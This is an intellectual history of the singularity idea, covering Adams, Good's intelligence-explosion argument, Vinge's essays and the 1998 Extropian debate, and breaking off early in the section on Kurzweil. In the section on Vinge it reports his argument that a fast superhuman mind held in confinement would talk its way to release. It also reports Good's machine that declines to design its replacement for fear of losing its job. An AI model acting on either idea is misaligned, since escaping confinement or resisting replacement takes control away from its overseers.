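# Vinge, Kurzweil and the Idea of Runaway Machine Intelligence: An Intellectual History

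## Basic terms, and the idea before Vinge

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes too fast, or becomes too strange, for present-day people to follow. In most versions, machine intelligence causes it. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and soon the most capable minds on Earth are no longer human. Two Americans gave the idea its best-known forms. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, published on it from 1983 on. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, built a general theory of technological growth around it in books published from 1990 to 2024. Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to cause a break, whereas Kurzweil expects smooth exponential growth that ends in a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

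### What the word has covered

Writers have used "singularity" for at least three claims. The first is that technology changes ever faster. The second is that a machine will design better machines than people can, and its successors will do the same. The third is that nobody living now can say what will happen past a certain point, because the minds in charge will be unlike ours or because events will happen too quickly for people to understand them.

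*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a finer division into nine overlapping theories. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) introduces acceleration, self-improvement and unpredictability within a few paragraphs, which may be why so many readers take them for a single thesis. But one can occur without the others. Technology could go on accelerating for a long time with people doing all the inventing. A self-improving machine could climb quickly to some level and stay there, in a world that is odd but possible to describe. And people have often failed to foresee the effects of technologies that spread slowly and had no intelligence, such as the printing press.

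"Intelligence explosion" is the British statistician I. J. Good's term for the runaway growth in machine intelligence that follows once a machine can design better machines than people can. Recursive self-improvement is the loop that would drive it: an AI system improves AI systems, which then carry out the next round of improvement. The loop can run without an explosion, since each round may yield less than the one before. An explosion also doesn't have to go on forever; Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, and takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Some writers, including Bess (2020) in *Plan B for Strong AI*, say "hard" and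 "soft" instead.

### Three shapes of growth

"Ever faster" can describe several mathematically different curves, and only some of them have a date built in.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. Something that doubles each year, for example, goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Its percentage growth rate stays constant, and stretches of the curve covering equal periods have the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upward therefore depends on the graph's scale.

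In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and is squared each year grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The yearly multiplier is 2, then 4, 16 and 256. The quantity soon becomes enormous, but it is still finite in every year.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant proportion. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half. A quantity that starts at 1 in year 0 reaches 2 in year 10, 4 in year 15, 8 in year 17.5 and 16 in year 18.75. The waiting times for infinitely many doublings add up to only twenty years, so the formula gives infinity at year 20. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, the formula must stop holding by year 20 at the latest.

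A forecaster can thus get a date from a hyperbolic curve alone. To get one from an exponential or double exponential curve, the forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as a computer with the power of a human brain, and find the year in which the curve crosses it.

### Henry Adams and the coal curve

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration of progress before electronic computers existed. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he estimated that the world's coal output, measured as usable power, doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. This figure combines growth in tonnage with improvements in engines, since he estimated that a ton of coal yielded three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving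 that figure every ten years gave Adams 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

All of that is exponential growth. For the longer run of history, Adams proposed a steeper "formula of squares", in which the force acting on the human mind in each century is the square of the force in the century before. He said he chose squares because they were simple and convenient, and that any other formula would do as well. He did not derive the formula from the coal figures.

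Five years later he made the squares the centre of the scheme. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), which appeared in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry. In his view, human thought changed phase much as ice becomes water and water becomes steam. It had passed from a religious phase into a mechanical one around 1600, and was now passing into an electric one. He illustrated the strength of successive phases with the numbers 6, 36 and 1296, each the square of the one before. This is double exponential growth. The next term is 1296 squared, about 1.7 million, which is finite, though Adams called it "equivalent to a straight line to infinity" and it would look that way on a graph.

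Adams calculated the length of each phase by running the rule backwards, taking the square root of the length of the phase before it. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about seventeen and a half, to 1917. An "ethereal" phase would follow for about four years and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, to 2000, the last phase would end in about 2025. Adams regarded the difference as negligible.

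Later readers have tended to remember the year 2025. Fisher and Severini say Adams predicted the straight line to infinity "by or before the year 2025", but this merges two separate claims. Adams applied the image of the line to the twentieth century as a whole, and 2025 was his fallback date for the end of the series. His method supports neither date, because the square root of a span of time depends on the unit used. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but if the same span is written as 3,600 months, the result is 60 months, or five years.

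Adams tried to fit a curve to technological history and predict the future from it. He also worried that people would be unable to understand new ideas. The average man of 1850, he wrote, could understand Darwin but not the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, and one more generation at the same pace "would require a new social mind". He was not writing about thinking machines, and he left open whether thought would settle into a long stationary period or the result would be as surprising as the change of water to vapour. Fisher and Severini count him among the forerunners whom most accounts of the movement overlook, which is a reason for caution about calling him an influence on Vinge or Kurzweil.

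### Turing's question and von Neumann's remark

Once electronic computers existed, the mathematician Alan Turing raised a possibility that Adams had left out, that of a machine more intelligent than people. If a machine can think, he said in 1951, it "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing adds that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. The machine he describes does not yet build its own successor.

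The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled it in a 1958 memoir of von Neumann, who had died the year before. They had discussed the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made in human life. Progress seemed to be heading for what Ulam called "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

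The passage is a one-sentence paraphrase of von Neumann. It mentions acceleration and a limit but not machine intelligence, so accounts that credit him with foreseeing machines that surpass people in everything read a good deal into it. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, not the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential to the idea. The word "essential" in von Neumann's phrase "essential singularity" is also puzzling. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, instead of settling down or heading steadily off to infinity. That meaning would suit a future nobody can predict, but we can't tell from a second-hand report whether von Neumann meant the term technically.

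### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, developed in stages the idea that machines could design better machines. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958 and which the company issued the following June, defines learning as modifying a procedure, in the light of experience, so that it tends to improve. The method for modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, "of type II", which can also be improved through learning, and so on upward. Later in the lecture, Good imagined setting a sufficiently good machine to work designing a better one. He said that an "explosion" would clearly occur, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

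In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. One would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

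The most widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it gives the argument itself in three sentences. The steps of that argument are written out below.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
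2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
5. Each better machine could design a still better one, easily enough for the process to continue.
6. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
7. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

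Good spent most of the paper on whether people can build the machine. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, with very many parts working at once, and to learn from reward and correction much as a child does. If people can build it, the step to better machines is fairly secure. The first ultraintelligent machine would be a far better designer than the people who designed it, so it should be able to improve on their work if a better design exists.

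Good's text leaves out step 5, and he writes "unquestionably" where he should defend it. The explosion depends on this step, because progress can still slow down even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and designs one that scores 150, and every later gain is half the one before, so that the next scores are 175, 187.5 and 193.75. Each machine improves on its designer, but no machine ever reaches 200. There is also no explosion if the gains stay the same size but every new design takes twice as long as the last.

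Good did address some related difficulties. Some people objected that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because parents already produce human brains with less trouble. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This estimate covers only the step human engineers would take, and leaves open how hard further improvements would be for the machines. He also considered a machine that declined to design its replacement for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That explains why a machine might be willing to improve itself, but not how difficult the improvements would be.

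In 1962, Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but judged it "odds on" that none existed. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would face problems of organisation it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large, but he preferred other explanations for the limits of human brains. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. These doubts appeared in print three years before Good's famous 1965 paragraph. James Barrat, in a book extract that Gizmodo published, calls that paragraph a "simple and elegant proof", which is too generous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, starts from the same paragraph but treats the growth that comes from using intelligence to make more intelligence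 as an open problem.

Good's proviso about control deserves as much attention as the explosion. He hoped the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and did not claim to know how himself. That hope assumes some control already. He also recognised that the machine might either give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

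Good also thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one had built one by 1978 or by the end of the century. Neither missed date refutes the argument, which is conditional on the machine's existence and doesn't predict when it will arrive.

### The main texts, 1965 to 2024

- **1965:** Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.
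- **1983:** Vinge, a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, his first published statement that a singularity is coming.
- **1990:** Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*.
- **1993:** Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.
- **2001:** Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay.
- **2005:** Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2010:** David Chalmers, a philosopher, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*.
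- **2014:** Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, *Superintelligence*.
- **2024:** Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

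## Vinge: superhuman minds and the limit of prediction

### A problem for storytellers

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) came to the Singularity through fiction. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, he kept his university post until 2000, when he retired to write full time. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!* article, its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee with a wireless link in his brain, whose intelligence experimenters have surgically raised to a human level. Vinge thus began with what he later called intelligence amplification, the joining of brains to computers and networks, rather than with a thinking machine. He told the magazine *Lightspeed* that intelligence amplification was the subject of the first story he sold and in many ways still the most attractive path to the Singularity.

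A writer can portray a chimpanzee with human intelligence because the writer has human intelligence too. Vinge then proposed a sequel about a superintelligent human. John W. Campbell Jr., the editor of *Analog*, turned it down, saying that nobody can write such a story. The Classics of Science Fiction blog post *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls this silly, because Campbell had published stories about space travel, atomic bombs and robots long before any of them existed. But a writer can describe a rocket from the outside without knowing how to build one, whereas a character who is cleverer than everyone else has to do clever things on the page, and the writer has to think of them. A writer can partly get around this by spending a month working out a plan that the character makes in a second, but the character is then only faster than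 a person and has no ideas that a person couldn't have had.

In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes, Vinge says he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if people ever made a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He made this argument in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*.

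In the column, Vinge compares the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and says it already troubled a number of science fiction writers. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, so that the world stayed intelligible. Brand (1999) explains in *The Singularity* that when a large enough star collapses, its gravity becomes too strong for light to escape. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing escapes. The singularity lies at the centre, where the known laws of physics break down, so strictly the horizon is what blocks an outsider's view.

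Vinge later loosened the comparison. His slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* describe a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite, and a physical one as a place where the rules change profoundly. So his Singularity doesn't depend on a growth formula that reaches infinity on a certain date, and he never supplied one.

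*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) turns the writer's difficulty into a plot. Its characters have spent the crucial period cut off from time inside devices called "bobbles", and when they come out, the rest of humanity has gone. They piece together what they can. As Brand tells it, innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, and at that point the record stops. The characters call what happened the Singularity. Past it, they say, "extrapolation breaks down", and following events would require new models that no human mind could grasp. Vinge can show the approach and the empty world afterwards without having to portray the superhuman minds. In an afterword dated 1985, he predicted that the real event would come within his readers' lifetimes.

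*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which won Vinge his first Hugo award according to Blaschke's interview with him in *Strange Horizons*, uses geography to keep superhuman minds at a distance. The galaxy is divided into zones, and the physics of each zone limits how complex thought and organisation can become there. Civilisations in the "High Beyond" make goods that those lower down cannot make even when they understand them. Damien Sullivan, one of the correspondents in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), rightly calls the mechanism "authorial magic", since Vinge invented a law of nature so that characters of roughly human ability could have an adventure. Vinge was open about this. In notes he added to his essay in 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he says that science fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying superhuman machines or keeping them away from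 the plot.

The difficulty that writers felt shows only that people can't easily imagine a greater mind from the inside, which would be true even if nobody ever built one. To make a forecast, Vinge also needed an argument that such minds were coming.

### The 1993 argument

Vinge set out that argument for the NASA symposium in March 1993, listing four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so intimately connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

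Vinge treats the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This would be sound if the routes could fail independently, but he says that the first three depend in large part on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stops improving, all four are set back. The routes are more independent in the knowledge they need. A surgeon or an interface designer could improve a working brain without the full understanding of thought needed to program a mind from scratch.

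Vinge then moves from human-equivalent to superhuman machines. If people can create human equivalence in a machine, he writes in a parenthesis, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. He asserts this step without arguing for it, whereas Good at least offered an argument, with his guess that the better machine would cost about twice as much.

Vinge then draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection tests a design by letting creatures live or die. In Vinge's phrase, the world acts as its own simulator. People can run the test in their heads. Someone who wonders whether a branch will hold can picture the fall and choose another branch, whereas natural selection improves such choices only after a number of climbers have died. This lets people solve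 many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Vinge concludes that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would put the world in a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

Vinge sees no reason why progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence wouldn't include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". He calls the result an exponential runaway. If each round took a fixed fraction of the time of the round before, the curve would be steeper than exponential, but he gives no fraction and no equation. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote equations for the claim.

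### How fast, and on what evidence

Almost everything Vinge says about speed rests on the comparison with natural selection. The comparison supports only the modest claim that a quicker way of testing ideas can greatly increase the pace of invention. It doesn't show that the next jump will be as large or come sooner. A simulation is also only as good as the knowledge that goes into it. Where nobody knows the rules, as with an untested drug or a new material, someone still has to do the experiment, which can't be hurried. The precedent is also awkward because people could picture the consequences of their actions for many thousands of years before they built a steam engine.

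In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to make Vinge's claim more precise. By his account in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied, and an open discussion then ran for two weeks on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished comments by eight of the participants.

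In a message to the list (*Singularity*), Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and raised two objections. First, progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years that ended about a century earlier, although human brains, the processors involved, had become no faster. Second, computers had become enormously faster in the century since, but the rate of progress had not increased much, at least as economists measure it by the growth of world output.

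In the exchange preserved by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney, a regular on the list, offered a defence. He suggested that computers might matter little until their total power rivals that of all human brains together, and then matter a great deal. This answers the second objection, because a threshold that hasn't been crossed wouldn't yet have affected the growth figures, but it leaves open how fast growth would be afterwards. Hanson pointed out that even if total computing power did set the pace, and kept growing at its existing rate, it would double perhaps every two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. On timing, Vinge replied that machines would run simulations faster than brains do, so he thought it "plausible" that the speed-up would look vertical compared with the human phase.

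Vinge also changed his figures for the speed of the transition over time, and he did not derive any of them. In 1993 he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and mentioned Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", where the major changes take hours. In 2003 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. By September 2005 the hard version took perhaps less than a hundred hours and the soft one "years".

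Vinge, the man most closely associated with the Singularity, ranked the possible outcomes in a message to the list. Finney and colleagues include it, with his warning that betting on such things was "really foolish". He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from fine-grained distributed systems, made up of many small communicating processors. Second was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines merging into one superhuman entity. Vinge expected Metaman to be a very gentle takeoff, and recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence saying that this version had happened centuries ago.

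### Fast minds and greater minds

Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed physically confining superhuman machines or binding them with rules so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge argues that confinement would fail. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Over some years of thinking, Vinge argues, the prisoner would surely find a piece of "helpful advice" that led to release.

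He calls this "weak superhumanity", a mind of human kind at a much higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" is something more, which he admits is hard to describe. He suggests imagining a dog's mind running very fast, and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He expects strongly superhuman entities to communicate at variable rates, some far higher than speech allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

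The two halves of Vinge's thesis depend on different sides of this distinction. His argument for speed is about running simulations faster, which by itself yields only the weak kind. His argument that the future is beyond understanding needs the strong kind, since a person given enough time could follow the thoughts of a fast human-like mind. He gives no reason why the weak kind should soon produce the strong. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, made this his main objection in 1998. He observed that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to reach a higher level. A faster researcher without better ideas about intelligence might get stuck at the same point sooner. More expected a "Surge" over years or decades, because the pace of institutions and physical work would hold back even a very capable mind.

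One could answer More on Vinge's behalf that much of a million years of research might go into finding the missing ideas. That answer is reasonable if the obstacle is thinking time, but weak if the obstacle is the need for experimental data, or if a fast human-like mind would "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time, as Vinge himself thought a weakly superhuman entity probably would.

### Why nobody could stop it

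Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Laws against such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first. He applies the same reasoning to safety rules built into a machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the dangerous models.

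This argument is in tension with Vinge's insistence elsewhere in the paper that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, the nation or company that builds one gains no lasting advantage, and a competitor who understood this would have a reason to stop just short. Competition can then explain the final step only as an accident. Each earlier step does bring an advantage, nobody knows which step is the last, and Vinge expects the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who thought they were just adjusting some parameters. On that reading, competitors would build a superhuman machine by accident because they couldn't tell how close they were, and a reliable way to measure this would weaken the argument considerably.

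The claim also assumes that governments can't maintain a joint ban, and Vinge doesn't discuss how they might inspect or enforce one. His evidence is the incentives themselves and a brief reference to the law against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He does say that people are free to set the initial conditions, since even a large avalanche starts with something small, though they may not know which nudge is the right one. In 2003 he tied this freedom to speed, because only a soft takeoff would allow planning and experiment. He thought the most nightmarish form of hard takeoff was an arms race between two nations, with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into its last few hours.

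### Intelligence amplification

Vinge noted that people who talk about superhuman intelligence usually have an AI project in mind, but he thought it "very likely" that intelligence amplification was a much easier way to achieve it. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on a working mind ought to be easier than discovering what a mind is and then making one. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

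Some of the projects he proposed were ordinary computer science even then. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, decision-support software that took guidance from its user as well as giving it, and interfaces that didn't tie people to a desk. He thought the internet was moving fastest and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". Other proposals, such as a direct link to the brain, were closer to "Bookworm, Run!". He wrote that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second.

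Vinge's easier route becomes harder when it requires connecting hardware directly to the brain. Tapping the optic nerve would take an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding a channel to the brain's existing ones would be "vastly more intractable", and his best idea was to put the hardware in place while an animal embryo's brain was still forming. The argument that a working mind gives designers a head start is therefore strongest for tools outside the skull, where a person still does the thinking at human speed.

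Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer, but he conceded that he couldn't show it. An informal reviewer of the paper had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, and a machine built from scratch might be less aggressive. By 2005 Vinge had regained some optimism. He argued that amplified researchers might keep up with events as the runaway approached, and that governments should encourage public work in the field because they couldn't ban secret military work.

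### The futures in which it fails

Unlike many forecasters, Vinge described what it would look like if his prediction failed. The 1993 paper draws on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants thought computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

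Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come if that last group was right, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machines cannot think as people do. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Better chips need more complicated designs, and engineers who could not automate the design work would eventually be unable to produce the next generation. The world would have very powerful hardware, but no machine would ever become aware. Progress would end, although the period would probably feel like a golden age.

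Ten years later he decided that this passage had missed the best objection, which was that people might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. In his 2003 notes Vinge gives this a half-serious formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's Law being the observation that chips improve exponentially. The counterpoint is that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system increases only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, or E = k log H. If hardware a thousand times better than some baseline gives 3 units of effectiveness, hardware a million times better gives 6, and reaching 12 takes hardware a million million times better. Each doubling of effectiveness requires squaring the improvement in hardware. Exponential growth in chips would then produce only straight-line growth in what the chips can do,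 so there would be no runaway.

Vinge offered no measurements in support, but he suggested watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to big parallel systems. The latter might allow people to teach machines instead of specifying them. Neural networks belong to this second trend, which produced today's leading AI systems.

In February 2007, Vinge devoted a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, to the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. The text, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), begins with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects that try to exploit new hardware fail more and more spectacularly. In a fully automatic air traffic system, a single bug brings a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use, so manufacturers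 slow down and Moore's law fails even though there is no physical barrier. Vinge imagines elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the Singularity is.

Vinge then describes three long futures. In the first, the nuclear standoff returns and may end in war. In the second, population falls peacefully, everyone lives well and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years. In the third, which Vinge feared was much more plausible than the second, civilisation goes through repeated disasters and recoveries. He urged self-sufficient settlements off the Earth as the best insurance, and wanted the cost of reaching orbit cut at least tenfold first. He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

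These failure stories make the thesis more than a bare prophecy, because they describe symptoms that people can look for. They also show how Vinge's method changed. In 1993 he expected the event to fall between 2005 and 2030, largely on the basis of the hardware trend. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he told an audience of computing professionals not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to work out several credible scenarios instead.

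### Can anyone know what lies beyond?

Vinge stated the limit on prediction most strongly in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which is recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He described his vision as "very narrow" and said that if people make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow and the human era will end. He called this change a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

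Taken literally, the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after superhuman minds arrive undermines much of what Vinge wrote. He said that the change would be very fast, that it might kill everyone, that intelligent machines might work as one-sided drudges inside larger minds, and that selves would merge and divide. His forecast of the arrival itself is unaffected because it concerns events before that point. His claim about speed may also hold for the first step, which human engineers take. But superhuman minds carry out all the later rounds of improvement, and if nobody can know anything about what they do, nobody can know how quickly they will do it, or whether they will do it at all. The same is true of his warnings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that if people couldn't know anything about the world after the event, they would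 have no reason to try to make it happen in a good way rather than a bad one. Vinge's advice about choosing the initial conditions would then be pointless.

Pressed by the commentators, Vinge gave up the strong version of his position, that the aftermath would be unknowable. In the message that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked speculating about the aftermath, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson answered "Uncle", the American schoolyard word for surrender. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory to test, but now concluded that "singularity" seemed to mean just that big changes will come with superhumans.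 Hanson considered the dramatic opinions about timing and speed separate from the concept, and said Vinge wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

That was a little harsh, since Vinge did defend one further idea. Michael Lorrey had suggested on the list that the singularity is really a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent and see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way, but he doubted that this would still be the same person. He wrote that a child includes the embryo it grew from, yet it would be odd to describe childhood as the embryo moving its horizon. This makes the barrier relative to a kind of mind, which is easier to defend than a barrier for every mind. It also leaves open how much an unimproved human can work out. In the 2007 talk, however, Vinge again said that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable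 "as opera is to a flatworm".

Finney had already challenged such comparisons. He argued that an insect understands nothing, so the relevant question is whether its built-in model of the world works when the world contains people. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape humans with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Hanson objected to the animal comparison itself, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have general language and can describe minds quite unlike their own.

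Some constraints would apply to any mind, however intelligent. Hanson had tried to reason about the far future from selection, arguing that where many agents compete, those that spread and hold on to resources become common, whatever they think about. Bostrom agreed that competition would make some behaviour predictable, but he suspected there might be only one dominant agent, which would not face that pressure. He thought the values of whoever built the first superintelligence would be a better guide. The physicist Michael Nielsen turned to physical law. Relativity gives strong grounds for thinking that no machine can signal faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown quantum states, which physicists proved only in 1982 from principles known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that no computer, classical or quantum, can solve certain problems efficiently.

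These replies refute the claim that people can know nothing, but they don't answer the questions that worried Vinge. The speed of light limits how quickly a superhuman civilisation could spread, but we can't infer from that whether people would survive at the centre of it. Finney's insects are also a selected sample, because natural selection shaped their instincts over a very long time and removed the species whose instincts failed. Even so, the butterfly's rule about large animals doesn't help it when a farmer ploughs up the meadow.

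## Kurzweil: a law of accelerating technological change

### From an inventor's charts to a law

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), a book of more than 600 pages based on trend extrapolations. Vinge advised computing professionals that same year not to accept such extrapolations. Kurzweil had come to forecasting through business, whereas Vinge came to it through fiction. In the book, Kurzweil recalls realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers can't get them to work. A product takes years to develop, so its inventor has to design it around the parts that will be on sale when it is finished. Kurzweil began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, and in the 1980s he extended the models decades further than any product required.

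*The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) came out of that work. By Kurzweil's own account, it made extensive predictions for the next two decades and ended with machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence, which he expected before 2050. He found it hard to see past that point. During the 1990s he gathered more figures and developed a theory of why the trends should continue, which he called the law of accelerating returns. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) examined human life after the boundary between human and machine thought has blurred, a subject he had left out of the 1990 book.

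He then widened the law and later narrowed it. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he wrote that it "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". The 2005 book turns it into a history of the universe in six epochs, from the first atoms to a cosmos saturated with intelligence, and adds a chapter of replies to critics. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) returns to his forecasts of human-level computers by 2029 and a merger of human and artificial intelligence. It ties the law mainly to information technologies because, he argues, each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design.

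### How the law works

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, one stage produces a capability and the next stage uses it as a tool. DNA gave living things a way to record which designs had worked. Evolution guided by DNA produced brains, and people used their brains to make tools and then better ones. One of Kurzweil's examples is computer-aided design, in which engineers use existing computers to design the next generation more quickly. Progress speeds up because each stage begins with better tools than the one before.

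Investment adds a further feedback loop, because people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil points out that the computer industry was a handful of projects in the 1940s and took in more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. He thinks the added investment raises the growth rate itself, which makes the growth double exponential. But spending on computers can grow faster than the economy only until computers take up most of the economy.

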